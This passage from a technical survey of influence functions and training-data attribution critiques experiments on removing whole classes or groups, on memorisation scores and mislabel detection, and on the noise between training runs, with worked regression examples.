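Suppose we delete both (3,3) and (4,8) from the four-point regression. The first-order estimate of the change in slope is xe/H for each point, or 0.160 for (3,3) and −0.249 for (4,8), for a total of −0.089. The two remaining points lie on the line y = x, so the slope actually falls from 1.533 to 1, a change of −0.533, which is six times the estimate.

The error in the first-order estimate comes from the curvature, not the gradients. The gradients sum to −2.667, and dividing this by 5, the curvature of the two remaining points, gives the exact change of −0.533. The first-order estimate divides by 30, the curvature of all four points. Removing one image from 60,000 hardly changes the curvature, but removing a whole class may remove most of the curvature in the directions that distinguish it from other classes.

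Adding up exact single-point effects doesn't work either, because the effect of deleting a point depends on which other points are still there. Deleting only (3,3) raises the slope by 0.229, and deleting only (4,8) lowers it by 0.533, for a total of −0.305. But deleting both lowers the slope by 0.533, because once (4,8) is gone, the new line already passes through (3,3) and deleting that point changes nothing.

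The members of a class also resemble one another, so each can partly stand in for the rest. In linear regression, deleting m identical copies of an example changes the prediction for it by

mve / (1 − mv).

With 900 copies and v = 0.001, deleting one copy changes the prediction by 0.001e and deleting all of them changes it by 9e, which is 9,000 times as much. The first-order estimates sum to 0.9e. Each copy looks unimportant by itself because the other 899 keep the prediction nearly unchanged when it is deleted.

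A ranking of classes by how sensitive a model is to their removal can depend heavily on which test images are used. A network trained from scratch without shirts learns to give the label "shirt" almost no probability, so it will misclassify essentially every shirt. The same would be true of any other missing class. The network's predictions for the other nine classes may improve, since it can no longer mistake a pullover for a shirt.

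### The class-removal test

Nickl and colleagues used a LeNet5 and the 546,000-parameter network from their other tests on MNIST, and a LeNet5 and a small fully connected network with about 26,000 parameters on Fashion-MNIST. They removed each class in turn, continued training from the original parameters for 1,000 passes over the remaining data, and measured the test loss. They plotted the test loss against an estimated leave-one-class-out loss, which is the loss on the removed training images after adjusting the network's outputs for the removal.

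Nickl and colleagues describe the correlation as good for all four networks. On Fashion-MNIST, Shirt and Pullover were the most sensitive classes, and Bag and Trouser the least. This order is plausible, since shirts look like pullovers and coats, while few other items look like trousers. In an earlier version of the paper, they list 3, 9 and 5 as the most sensitive MNIST digits and 0 and 1 as the least.

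However, the estimate hardly takes the removal of the class into account. The first-order change in the output for image i should be

∇fᵢᵀH⁻¹ × (sum of the gradients of all images in the class).

To save computation, Nickl and colleagues keep only vᵢeᵢ, as they did for smaller groups. This amounts to using the gradient of image i alone instead of the sum, which for a Fashion-MNIST class has 6,000 gradients. They say the results might improve without this substitution. The full sum need not take much computation, because one can add up the gradients of a class, multiply the total by H⁻¹ once, and take the product with each image's ∇fᵢ.

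After the substitution, the leave-one-class-out loss for shirts is

sum of ℓᵢ(fᵢ + vᵢeᵢ) over all shirts.

These terms also make up the leave-one-out loss in the earlier test-loss experiments, so adding the results for the ten classes gives the leave-one-out loss for the whole training set. The result for shirts therefore estimates how well the original network predicts an unseen shirt after training on thousands of others. The experiment shows that classes on which the network already generalises poorly also have a high test loss after removal, which is a much narrower finding than predicting the effect of removing a class.

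The plot scales fit this reading. In the earlier version, the Fashion-MNIST axes run to about 5 for the measured test loss and about 1 for the estimate. On MNIST, they run to about 4 and 0.11. The estimates may rank the classes well, but they are far too small to predict the loss.

Nickl and colleagues do not say whether the test set still contained the removed class, but it probably did. Without shirts in the test set, the task would be easier, so removing shirts should have given one of the lowest test losses, not one of the highest. If the test set contained all ten classes, an average loss near 5 would require a loss of almost 50 on each image of the removed class, or a probability of about 10⁻²² for the correct label. It seems more likely that they measured the loss only on test images of the removed class. In that case, the plot shows how thoroughly the network forgot each class, but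 not how removing that class affected the other nine.

The retraining also used very low learning rates. It started at 0.0001 or 0.00001, depending on the network, while the original runs ended at 0.001. Summed over all steps, the learning rates in the retraining total between 0.03% and 2% of those in the original run. How much a network forgets under these conditions depends partly on how fast it starts to forget.

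That speed is closely related to training error. The network adds a constant to its output for "shirt". At a minimum of the training loss, ignoring the penalty on large parameters, the shirts' push on this constant exactly balances the push from all the other images. The shirts' push equals the probability that the network assigns to wrong classes, summed over all the shirts. If the network gives the average training shirt an 80% probability of being a shirt, removing the 6,000 shirts leaves an unbalanced push of 6,000 × 0.20 = 1,200. If it gives the average pair of trousers a 99% probability of being trousers, removing the trousers leaves a push of 60 on the constant for "trousers", so the network would start to forget shirts twenty times as fast as trousers.

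A simple baseline, such as each class's average training loss, might therefore rank the classes as well as the estimate does, and so might the original network's test loss on each class, which needs no Hessian. Nickl and colleagues don't compare the estimate with either, and they give no correlation coefficient. With ten classes, chance alone would usually produce a Spearman correlation anywhere between about −0.65 and 0.65. A strong relationship would still be visible, but ten points are too few to tell whether the variance improves on the error alone. Having two networks per dataset helps only a little, because both learned from the same images.

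Training from scratch would have been feasible here. Leaving out each of ten classes with five seeds takes 50 runs, and Nickl and colleagues had trained 96 networks from scratch on each of these datasets for the experiment on the penalty. They could then have measured the loss on the missing class separately from the loss on the other nine. The ranking might also have been different, since few other classes resemble trousers and the remaining data would do little to constrain the network's outputs for trousers.

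### Large groups in logistic regression

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger comparison with retraining, but only for linear classifiers. It uses binary or multiclass logistic regression on five datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, MNIST, and sentences about chemicals and diseases.

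For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They wanted to make the estimates fail, so most of the groups were coherent. Some contained examples with similar inputs or gradients, some came from a single class, and some contained the examples with the largest estimated influence on a test image. They then removed each group, retrained, and recorded the changes in a test prediction, the test loss, and the loss on the removed examples.

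The summed first-order estimates had Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99 with the actual effects, but they were usually too small, often by a lot. They were not consistently too small for groups whose removal lowered test loss. A stronger penalty on large parameters raised the correlation.

These correlations may overstate how well the method ranks classes. The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, both estimated and actual, so some of the agreement in ranking could come from size alone. The ten classes of Fashion-MNIST are all the same size, so size does not help rank them.

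Koh and colleagues also prove that a high correlation between first-order estimates and actual changes isn't guaranteed, even when every group consists of copies of one example. Suppose group A has mv = 0.9 and an error of 1, while group B has mv = 0.1 and an error of 10. The first-order estimates are 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, but the formula for copies gives actual changes of 9 and 1.1. Removing A has about eight times the effect of removing B because almost nothing else in the data constrains the prediction for A. A distinctive class that the model fits well may resemble A, and a class with many lookalikes may resemble B. For groups of different examples, Koh and colleagues constructed data in which the first-order estimate has the wrong sign.

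They could not fully explain why real datasets behaved so much better than the theory requires, and they did not settle whether neural networks would do the same.

Two of their applications used groups that arose naturally. In the chemical and disease data, people had written rules that label a sentence if it fits some pattern and otherwise leave it unlabelled. Each rule always gives the same label, so deleting the sentences it labelled removes part of one class. The estimated effects ranked the rules in the same order as retraining did. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. Deleting a large group changed the balance between the classes, which improved predictions for one class and worsened them for the other, so overall test loss alone would hide much of the effect.

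The other application used sentence pairs written by different crowdworkers, labeled by whether the two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. The estimated effects of removing one worker's examples had Spearman correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the effects measured by retraining, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict the effect here, so this result is better evidence than the constructed groups provide that the estimates can capture more than group size. However, the classifier was weak, with an accuracy of about 50% on three labels.

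### Correcting for curvature

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, most of the error came from keeping the curvature fixed. They compared the estimates with a Newton step, which subtracts the curvature of the removed examples before inverting:

change in parameters ≈ (H − sum of Hⱼ)⁻¹ × (sum of gⱼ),

where both sums run over the group. This is exact for linear regression, including the removal of (3,3) and (4,8). For logistic regression it was close to the retrained result on most of the datasets they checked, even where the first-order estimate was far off. This is the correction that Nickl and colleagues leave out of the MPE.

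The disadvantage is that each group needs its own inverse. This is manageable for ten classes if the model is small, but not when searching through thousands of possible groups for the most influential.

In logistic regression, the rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins divide an example's first-order estimate by 1 − h, which is equivalent to taking a Newton step for that example alone. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so the group of 100 examples with the largest estimated effect is the 100 examples with the highest scores.

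The rescaling corrects for the curvature each example contributes, but not for the curvature that similar examples contribute jointly. The next table compares these cases, giving each estimate as a fraction of the true change.

| Estimate | Deleting (3,3) and (4,8) | Deleting 900 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first-order estimates | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Sum of rescaled estimates | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Newton step for the whole group | 1.00 | 1.00 |

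Rescaling barely changes the estimate for each copy, because a leverage of only 0.001 means dividing by 0.999. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled sum stays close to the Newton step if the gradients and curvatures of different examples overlap little. As the largest overlap between two examples grows, the guarantee covers only smaller groups. For copies with v = 0.001, it covers groups of up to about 500. The bound on the error grows with the square of the group size.

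In the experiments, the rescaled estimates stayed accurate even for groups of similar examples, but the data suited the method. The dog and fish data, for example, have 1,800 images described by 2,048 features, so individual leverages can be high and the feature vectors of different images often point in largely different directions. The largest groups held 5% of the data, half the share of one class in a balanced ten-class dataset. A class of 6,000 images in a large dataset may instead have tiny individual leverages and a lot of shared curvature, in which case the rescaling would help least.

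### Correcting for interactions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct a different part of the estimate. They keep the first-order change in the parameters, δ, but improve the calculation of how that change affects the quantity of interest, such as test loss. If g_f and H_f are the gradient and Hessian of that quantity, the estimated effect of removing the group is

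g_fᵀδ + ½δᵀH_fδ.

The second term accounts for the curvature of the test loss. Because δ is a sum over the group, expanding this term gives one term for every pair of examples. In logistic regression with two classes, the term for examples a and b is proportional to the product of their errors, eₐe_b, times a measure of how similar their inputs are. Two examples with the same label have errors of the same sign, so if they are similar, their term is positive. Removing both then raises test loss by more than the sum of their separate estimates, because neither is left to replace the other. For similar examples with different labels, the term is negative.

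These terms should matter especially when the group is a whole class. Six thousand images with the same label form about 18 million pairs. The pairwise part of the estimate can grow with the square of the group's size, while the first-order part grows only in proportion to it.

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on MNIST to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They chose groups of similar examples, which ordinary influence functions handle poorly, and measured the change in average test loss. The Spearman correlation of the first-order estimates ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero in the harder cases. Adding the pairwise terms gave the highest correlation in every case and raised it by as much as 0.67. So the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found for linear models do not reliably hold for neural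 networks.

One likely reason for the large gain is the choice of average test loss. Training brings the parameters close to a point where this loss is low, so its gradient is small. A first-order estimate relies on that gradient and misses the effect of curvature, which accounts for much of the real change in loss. The gain might be smaller for the loss on a single badly predicted image, which can have a large gradient.

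The method doesn't correct δ itself. In the four-point regression, deleting (3,3) and (4,8) changes the loss at x = 5 with label 5 by −3.56. The first-order estimate is −1.19, and adding the pairwise terms moves it to −1.09. The correction makes the estimate slightly worse because it applies the right curvature of the test loss to an estimated change in slope that is six times too small. With the true change in slope, the same formula gives exactly −3.56. The method's success in the retraining tests is therefore in ranking groups, not in estimating the size of their effects. Heo and colleagues also tried adding an older second-order correction to δ, but it either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially.

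Interactions between examples also matter when selecting training data, because ranking examples individually can produce a less useful set than random selection. When Heo and colleagues picked small training sets from MNIST by first-order score, the top images came from only a few classes, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on a random selection. With the pairwise terms, the selection was about as varied as a random one and gave a lower test loss. They then selected 5% of a pool of instruction-following examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on seven tasks was 57.3 with first-order selection, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the pairwise terms.

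### Splitting a group into clusters

A group's first-order estimate can be near zero because none of its members matters or because large opposing effects cancel. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation within the group to improve the estimate. The method splits the group into clusters of examples with similar gradients and computes the first-order change in the parameters for each cluster. It then takes a weighted sum of these changes, with weights chosen using the curvature that remains after the group is removed.

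With one cluster, the method can only stretch or shrink the original estimate, which is enough in the four-point regression to correct −0.089 to the exact −0.533. With two clusters, it can also change the estimate's direction. The method is in effect a Newton step restricted to a few chosen directions, so it doesn't need a new inverse for each group.

Choi and colleagues compared the results with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the calculation that keeps a network close to its trained parameters. They removed random groups and predicted the change in loss for 100 test images. The table gives the median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Unlike a rank correlation, R² falls when estimates have the wrong size.

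| Model and data | Share removed | One cluster | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

Using one cluster improved on the ordinary sum for all three models. The ordinary sum ranked the groups accurately in these tests, so the gain was mainly in estimating the size of each group's effect. Choi and colleagues also found that the ordinary estimate tended to be less accurate for groups whose members had more varied effects on the test image. High variation could therefore be used as a warning sign when retraining is not available.

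For the two neural networks, agreement with the PBRF doesn't establish agreement with retraining, for the reasons given in the discussion of Bae and colleagues' work. The logistic regression result is more informative because, for that kind of model, the PBRF and full retraining give the same answer if the damping equals the penalty used in training.

The random groups are a bigger limitation for questions about classes. Removing a random 10% of the data lowers the curvature by roughly 10% in every direction, so multiplying the whole estimate by about 1.1 fixes most of the error. This probably explains why one cluster did so well on MNIST. Removing a class lowers the curvature a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so clustering might help more, or a few directions might not be enough. Choi and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

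### ImageNet classes and transfer learning

Researchers can also measure the influence of classes directly if they can train enough networks. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*. In transfer learning, one trains a network on a large source dataset and then adapts it to a different target task. They trained several thousand networks, each on a random half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and adapted them to the target tasks. The influence of a source class is the average performance of the networks trained on it minus the average performance of those that were not.

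The design is efficient because every network provides information about all 1,000 classes. With 5,000 networks, about 2,500 would include any given class. If performance varied between networks with a standard deviation of one percentage point, averaging over them would reduce the standard error of each class's estimated influence to about 0.03 points. Removing one class at a time would take about 1,250 runs per class to reach the same precision, or 1.25 million in total.

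Removing source classes with a negative influence improved performance on a range of target tasks, so more training data is not always better, even when its labels are correct. Transfer learning also avoids the ambiguity in the Fashion-MNIST test. The target task has its own labels, so a fall in performance after deleting a source class can't simply reflect a missing label.

The measured influence differs somewhat from a leave-one-class-out effect because half of the other classes are missing too. Suppose a target task gains two points if the source data include at least one of two similar dog breeds. With all 1,000 classes present, removing either breed changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-class-out effect of zero. Among networks trained on random halves of the classes, those with the first breed always gain the two points, and those without it gain them only when the second breed is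 present, which is half the time. Each breed therefore has an influence of one point. Training on random halves thus shows that the breeds are useful, which leave-one-class-out retraining misses because each breed can substitute for the other.

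## Whether high sensitivity means harmful overfitting

If removing an example would change a model a lot, the model may have overfitted it, but the example may also be important to keep. People often assume it is overfitting and expect the model to improve if the example is deleted. Some evidence supports this, since mislabelled images often get high sensitivity scores, and the self-influence scores of a training set add up to an estimate of the gap between training and test loss. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret high self-influence as a sign that the model is overfitting an example or adjusting too much to fit it. However, *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) notes that self-influence is commonly used both to detect mislabelled samples and to choose the important ones to keep when shrinking a dataset.

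A direct test is to delete the high-scoring examples, retrain, and measure test accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) did this using scores measured by retraining, so errors in influence estimates don't affect the result.

### Memorisation scores

The memorisation score of example i is

P(a model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ) − P(a model trained without i predicts yᵢ),

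where both predictions are for the input xᵢ, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial parameters. A score of 1 means that models always get the example right after training on it and never otherwise. The cross-influence score of example i on a test example is the same difference, but for the test example's input and label. Both are leave-one-out effects measured in accuracy instead of loss.

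Measuring memorisation scores one example at a time is impractical. Estimating each score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image is in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200. Its estimated memorisation score is the share of the 2,800 that classify it correctly minus the share of the 1,200 that do.

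Each network contributes to every score, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet classes, so the estimates have low variance. The difference between one network trained with an image and one trained without it can only be −1, 0 or 1, and its standard deviation can be as high as 0.71. With 2,800 networks trained with the image and 1,200 without it, the standard deviation is at most 0.017. However, a full CIFAR-100 run takes four hours, so 4,000 runs on smaller subsets take more than 10,000 processor-hours.

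Training on subsets changes the scores of examples that can replace each other, as with the two similar dog breeds in the transfer-learning example. If an odd photograph appears twice and a network needs to see only one copy, each copy has an exact score of 0 but an estimated score of 0.3, because 30% of the networks trained without one copy also lack the other. A model can therefore memorise an example that has a low exact score. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that text with near-duplicates in a language model's training data is much easier to extract from the model than its self-influence suggests.

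About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang give the MNIST share only in a plot, and say that memorisation plays a much smaller role there. This follows from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which shows that the average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over possible training sets. If a network gets 99% of MNIST's test digits right, the gap is at most one percentage point. Scores are rarely negative, so at most about 4% of the training digits can score above 0.25.

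These networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so an image's score is roughly the probability that a network gets it wrong without training on it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score therefore measures generalisation. It proposes measuring memorisation by how well a network learns random labels for its training images, and finds no correlation between the two measures on CIFAR-100. A high score means that the rest of the data don't predict the image's label, which could be because the label is wrong or because the image is unusual. Feldman and Zhang found atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images among those with high scores.

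### Deleting the memorised examples

Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of random images were removed. Feldman and Zhang think this is probably because most random images are easy, so the network can do without them.

This is strong evidence against deleting every image with a high score. We can infer less about any particular image, because the group contained about 410,000 images, and some could be harmful while the rest are more useful than average.

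Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for individual training images that helped with individual test images. They selected same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and a cross-influence score of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
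| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs contain 964 different training images. Training without these images lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, averaged over 100 runs. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. In the published version of the paper, Feldman and Zhang compare the overall drop with the effect of removing 11,000 random images.

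However, Feldman and Zhang used the test set to choose these 964 images, so the loss on a new test set would probably be smaller. CIFAR-100 also has many near-duplicates. They report that cross-influence scores above 0.4 almost always involve near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorising such an image raises test accuracy because the test set contains almost the same picture, but it helps little with other images. More than 80% of the scores were below 0.4, though, and those pairs mostly show similar things photographed separately.

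The 964 images are only 5% of the CIFAR-100 images that scored above 0.25. The other 95% may still be useful. If a kind of image makes up one in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 has an 18% chance of containing one. A training image may also help several test images by less than 0.15 each.

Zheng and Jiang (2022) found similar evidence for text in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*. They fine-tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and sort questions by topic. They then used influence functions, instead of retraining, to estimate how much each example's predicted probability would fall if the example were given less weight in training. On all three tasks, removing the top-ranked examples lowered test accuracy markedly more than removing random ones.

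Zheng and Jiang also found that the top-ranked negative reviews contained more positive phrases than usual. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the top tenth by score, compared with 23% in the average negative review and 15% in the bottom tenth. A review that praises the acting before condemning the film is harder to classify, but a negative label is still correct.

Scores that take less compute than retraining may not find the same examples. Feldman and Zhang repeated their CIFAR-100 experiment but retrained only the last layer, using features learned from the full training set. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 before. The features had already adapted to the images left out of the retraining. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) also found that memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 didn't correlate with three faster measures of an example's importance, including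 one based on the size of its gradient.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman had predicted that memorisation would help. The theory treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species photographed from different angles and distances. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. A learner may be unable to classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one example from it.

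In a training set of n examples, some kinds of example appear exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising its one example reduces test error by about 1/n. If the kind is far rarer, memorising the example barely reduces test error. The learner can't tell from a single example which is the case, so it has to memorise the useless examples too in order to benefit from the useful ones.

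Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples it fails to fit),

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appears exactly once in the training set. Take 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a training set of 50,000 examples. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15%.

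This also explains how the examples responsible for the generalisation gap can be worth keeping. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 100 of which are the only one of their kind, and a network classifies a kind correctly if and only if it has trained on an example of it. Those 100 images each have a memorisation score of 1 and the rest have 0. The average score is 0.1, and the expected gap is 10 points, with 100% accuracy in training and 90% on test data. If each of the 100 kinds makes up 0.05% of all data on average, deleting the 100 images lowers test accuracy to 85%. Training accuracy stays at 100%, so the gap grows to 15 points.

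Wrong labels complicate the argument. If a mislabelled image has many similar images with correct labels, a learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. If it is the only one of its kind, the learner has nothing to compare it with, so fitting the given label is the best policy as long as most labels are right, even though it doesn't help in this case. Both kinds of mislabelled image can get the same memorisation score as a correctly labelled rare one.

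The theorem limits only learners that have nothing but the training set. A person who can look at the photograph, or who has more data, can do better by correcting the label. The theorem also assumes that a learner often can't work out the label of a new kind from the other kinds. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets, and memorising can lower performance when many labels are wrong. Feldman and Zhang's pairs are good evidence that some long-tail effect exists in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but they don't show how much of the memorisation it explains.

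### Finding wrong labels

Self-influence finds deliberately mislabelled data fairly well. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, and trained a logistic regression model on them. They then simulated a person checking the emails in ranked order and correcting wrong labels. Ranking by self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ranking by training loss. Because self-influence also depends on the variance, it can flag a wrong label that the model has already partly fitted.

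That comparison used a linear model. Zhu and Cangelosi also prefer self-influence to loss, but they didn't measure one against the other. With neural networks, self-influence may have only a small advantage over loss. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that influence functions and TracIn in effect measure the size of an example's gradient when the example is its own query, and that this gradient is proportional to the prediction error.

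The methods also rank similarly across tests. Garima and colleagues found TracIn far better than influence functions on CIFAR-10 when both used only the last layer. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a score based on hypothesis testing and compares it with other methods on MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong. The score matched TracIn and beat influence functions by about 4% and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, by about 14%.

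A method can find most of the wrong labels and still flag many correct ones. In Garima and colleagues' test, the 10,000 images at the top of TracIn's ranking included between 4,000 and 5,000 wrong labels, so at least half of the flagged images were labelled correctly. If only 1% of all the labels had been wrong, instead of 10%, and the top 10,000 had still included 80% of them, 96% of the flagged images would have been labelled correctly. It is reasonable for a person to check the flagged images, but deleting them all would discard many correctly labelled ones.

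Deliberately flipped labels are probably also easier to find than natural mistakes. Random flips mostly affect ordinary images, which have many neighbours whose labels conflict with the new one. According to Feldman, the mislabelled examples in most benchmark datasets are relatively atypical, and so much harder to distinguish from rare but correct ones. In a small test on natural mistakes, Zhu and Cangelosi looked at the 20 images with the highest self-influence in the original MNIST and judged 16 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. This is encouraging, but an ambiguous digit may have the right label, and the test covered only the extreme top of a ranking of 60,000 images.

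### When fitting the noise is optimal

Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, worked out how closely the best possible predictor fits its training data in a simple setting. The labels are y = Xθ + noise, where X holds the inputs, the parameters θ come from a known prior with mean zero, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². There are at least as many parameters as examples. A predictor that recovers Xθ exactly has an average squared training error of σ², while one that reproduces every label has zero error. Memorisation here means a training error far below σ².

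The simplest case is when each example has its own parameter, much like a dataset in which every example is the only one of its kind. Each label is then yᵢ = θᵢ + noise. If θᵢ is Gaussian with variance V, the best estimate of θᵢ is the observed label multiplied by V/(V + σ²), and the training error is

σ⁴/(V + σ²).

With V = 1 and σ² = 0.01, this is about 1% of the noise variance, so the best predictor reproduces the labels almost exactly, including their noise. With σ² = 100, it is 99% of the noise variance, and the best predictor hardly fits the labels.

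Other priors have two thresholds. Let V be the signal's average squared size per example, and let J be the Fisher information of the signal's distribution, also averaged per example. J is large when the prior confines the signal to a narrow region.

- If σ² ≤ 1/J, any predictor with a training error above Jσ⁴ does worse on new data than the best one, so memorisation is necessary.
- If σ² ≥ V, any predictor with a training error below σ² − V does worse than the best one, so overfitting is harmful.

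V is never smaller than 1/J. When σ² lies between 1/J and V, Cheng and Barber have no simple rule, and the best training error as a fraction of the noise can rise and fall as the noise increases. The change at the thresholds is gradual. In the one-parameter-per-example case, where V equals 1/J, the best training error at σ² = V is exactly half the noise variance.

If, under the prior, θ lies close to a space with fewer dimensions than there are examples, 1/J is close to zero, and memorisation is necessary only when there is almost no noise. The examples then share enough structure for each label to be predictable from the others. This fits Feldman's argument that memorising helps when labels are mostly right and the other examples can't replace them. But the result is for linear regression with a known prior, and nobody knows J or V for a set of photographs. It also concerns the training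 error as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which examples are harmful.

### Adding held-out data and a label check

Deciding whether an example is harmful requires knowing both how it affects predictions for other data and whether its label is right. The table shows why neither is enough alone.

| High-scoring training example | Effect on held-out data | Label check |
|---|---|---|
| Rare kind, correct label | Helps similar examples, if there are any | Passes |
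| Too rare to matter, correct label | None | Passes |
| Common kind, wrong label | May harm similar examples | Fails |
| Rare kind, wrong label | Harms similar examples, if there are any | Fails |

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), another survey, likewise explains that some memorised examples have little influence on test data because they are noisy, and others because the test set contains nothing like them. An effect near zero on held-out data is therefore a poor reason to delete an example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) also suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model with new combinations of their features. A search for similar images of the same class could miss this benefit.

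The influence formula can estimate a training example's effect on held-out data if the query is the average held-out loss instead of the loss on the example itself. But the held-out set needs correct labels and enough rare cases. If the same labeling mistake appears in both sets, a wrong training label will look helpful.

Networks trained without the image can be used for a first check of its label. If nearly all of them predict the same different label, the given one may be wrong. They may all misclassify a rare kind of image, though, such as a dog breed that looks like a wolf, so a person should decide. Correcting a wrong label is usually better than deleting the image, particularly when there are few others like it.

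Anyone who still wants to delete a group of examples can use Feldman and Zhang's control: retrain without the group, retrain without the same number of random examples, and compare the two models on data not used to choose the group. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points, or 28 test images, so the comparison needs several runs of each kind.

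## Random variation between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds usually differ, because the seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Their outputs on a given query may differ by much more than removing one example would change either output. Most of the difference between a model and a single copy retrained without an example may therefore be unrelated to the deletion, so a single retraining is a poor standard for judging an estimate of that example's influence.

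Suppose removing an example raises a query's loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference in loss between a model trained with the example and one trained without it has a standard deviation of 0.071, about 70 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 20,000 runs of each kind. Pairing runs that use the same seed, one with the example and one without, reduces this number if their losses are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.99, 200 pairs are enough.

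Noise also limits how accurate an estimate can appear. If the noise in a single comparison is eight times the spread of the true effects across examples, even a perfect estimate has a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the measured effects. Averaging over 100 comparisons raises this maximum to 0.78, and averaging over 300 raises it to 0.91. A correlation near zero, like those for cold-start retraining in the 2022 decomposition of influence errors, can therefore come from bad estimates or from noisy measurements. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores are much less affected because they average over thousands of networks.

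### Noise compared with leave-one-out effects

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured the noise directly in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used two tiny datasets, one of 150 training images from three classes of MNIST and one of 500 from CIFAR-10, so that they could leave out each training image in turn and retrain. With and without each image, they trained a small convolutional network from ten random starting points and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether each training image's average effect on each test image was distinguishable from zero.

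Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average p-value over all pairs of a training image and a test image was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When all runs started from the same parameters and only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise. Bigger models were noisier. With only the batches varying on MNIST, adding a third layer raised the average to 0.370, and the average was 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network.

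The absolute p-values are hard to interpret, although comparisons between settings are more trustworthy. The test understates the noise by treating all 2,500 pairings of a model trained with the image and a model trained without it as separate measurements, even though they come from only 20 training runs. It also overstates the noise by ignoring that runs with and without the image share their starting points. A sound test would give an average p-value of 0.5 if no image had any effect, so the average of 0.692 on CIFAR-10 suggests that the second error was larger there.

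Nguyen and colleagues also averaged influence functions and two simpler gradient scores over the same models, and found that none of the averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. With ten runs per condition, the lack of correlation could still be mostly due to noise in the measured effects. The methods were better at predicting which pairs of images had variable effects. Few pairs had effects that were large compared with the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs. This advice is safe, but finding such pairs requires repeated training, which attribution is meant to avoid.

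### Predicting the distribution over runs

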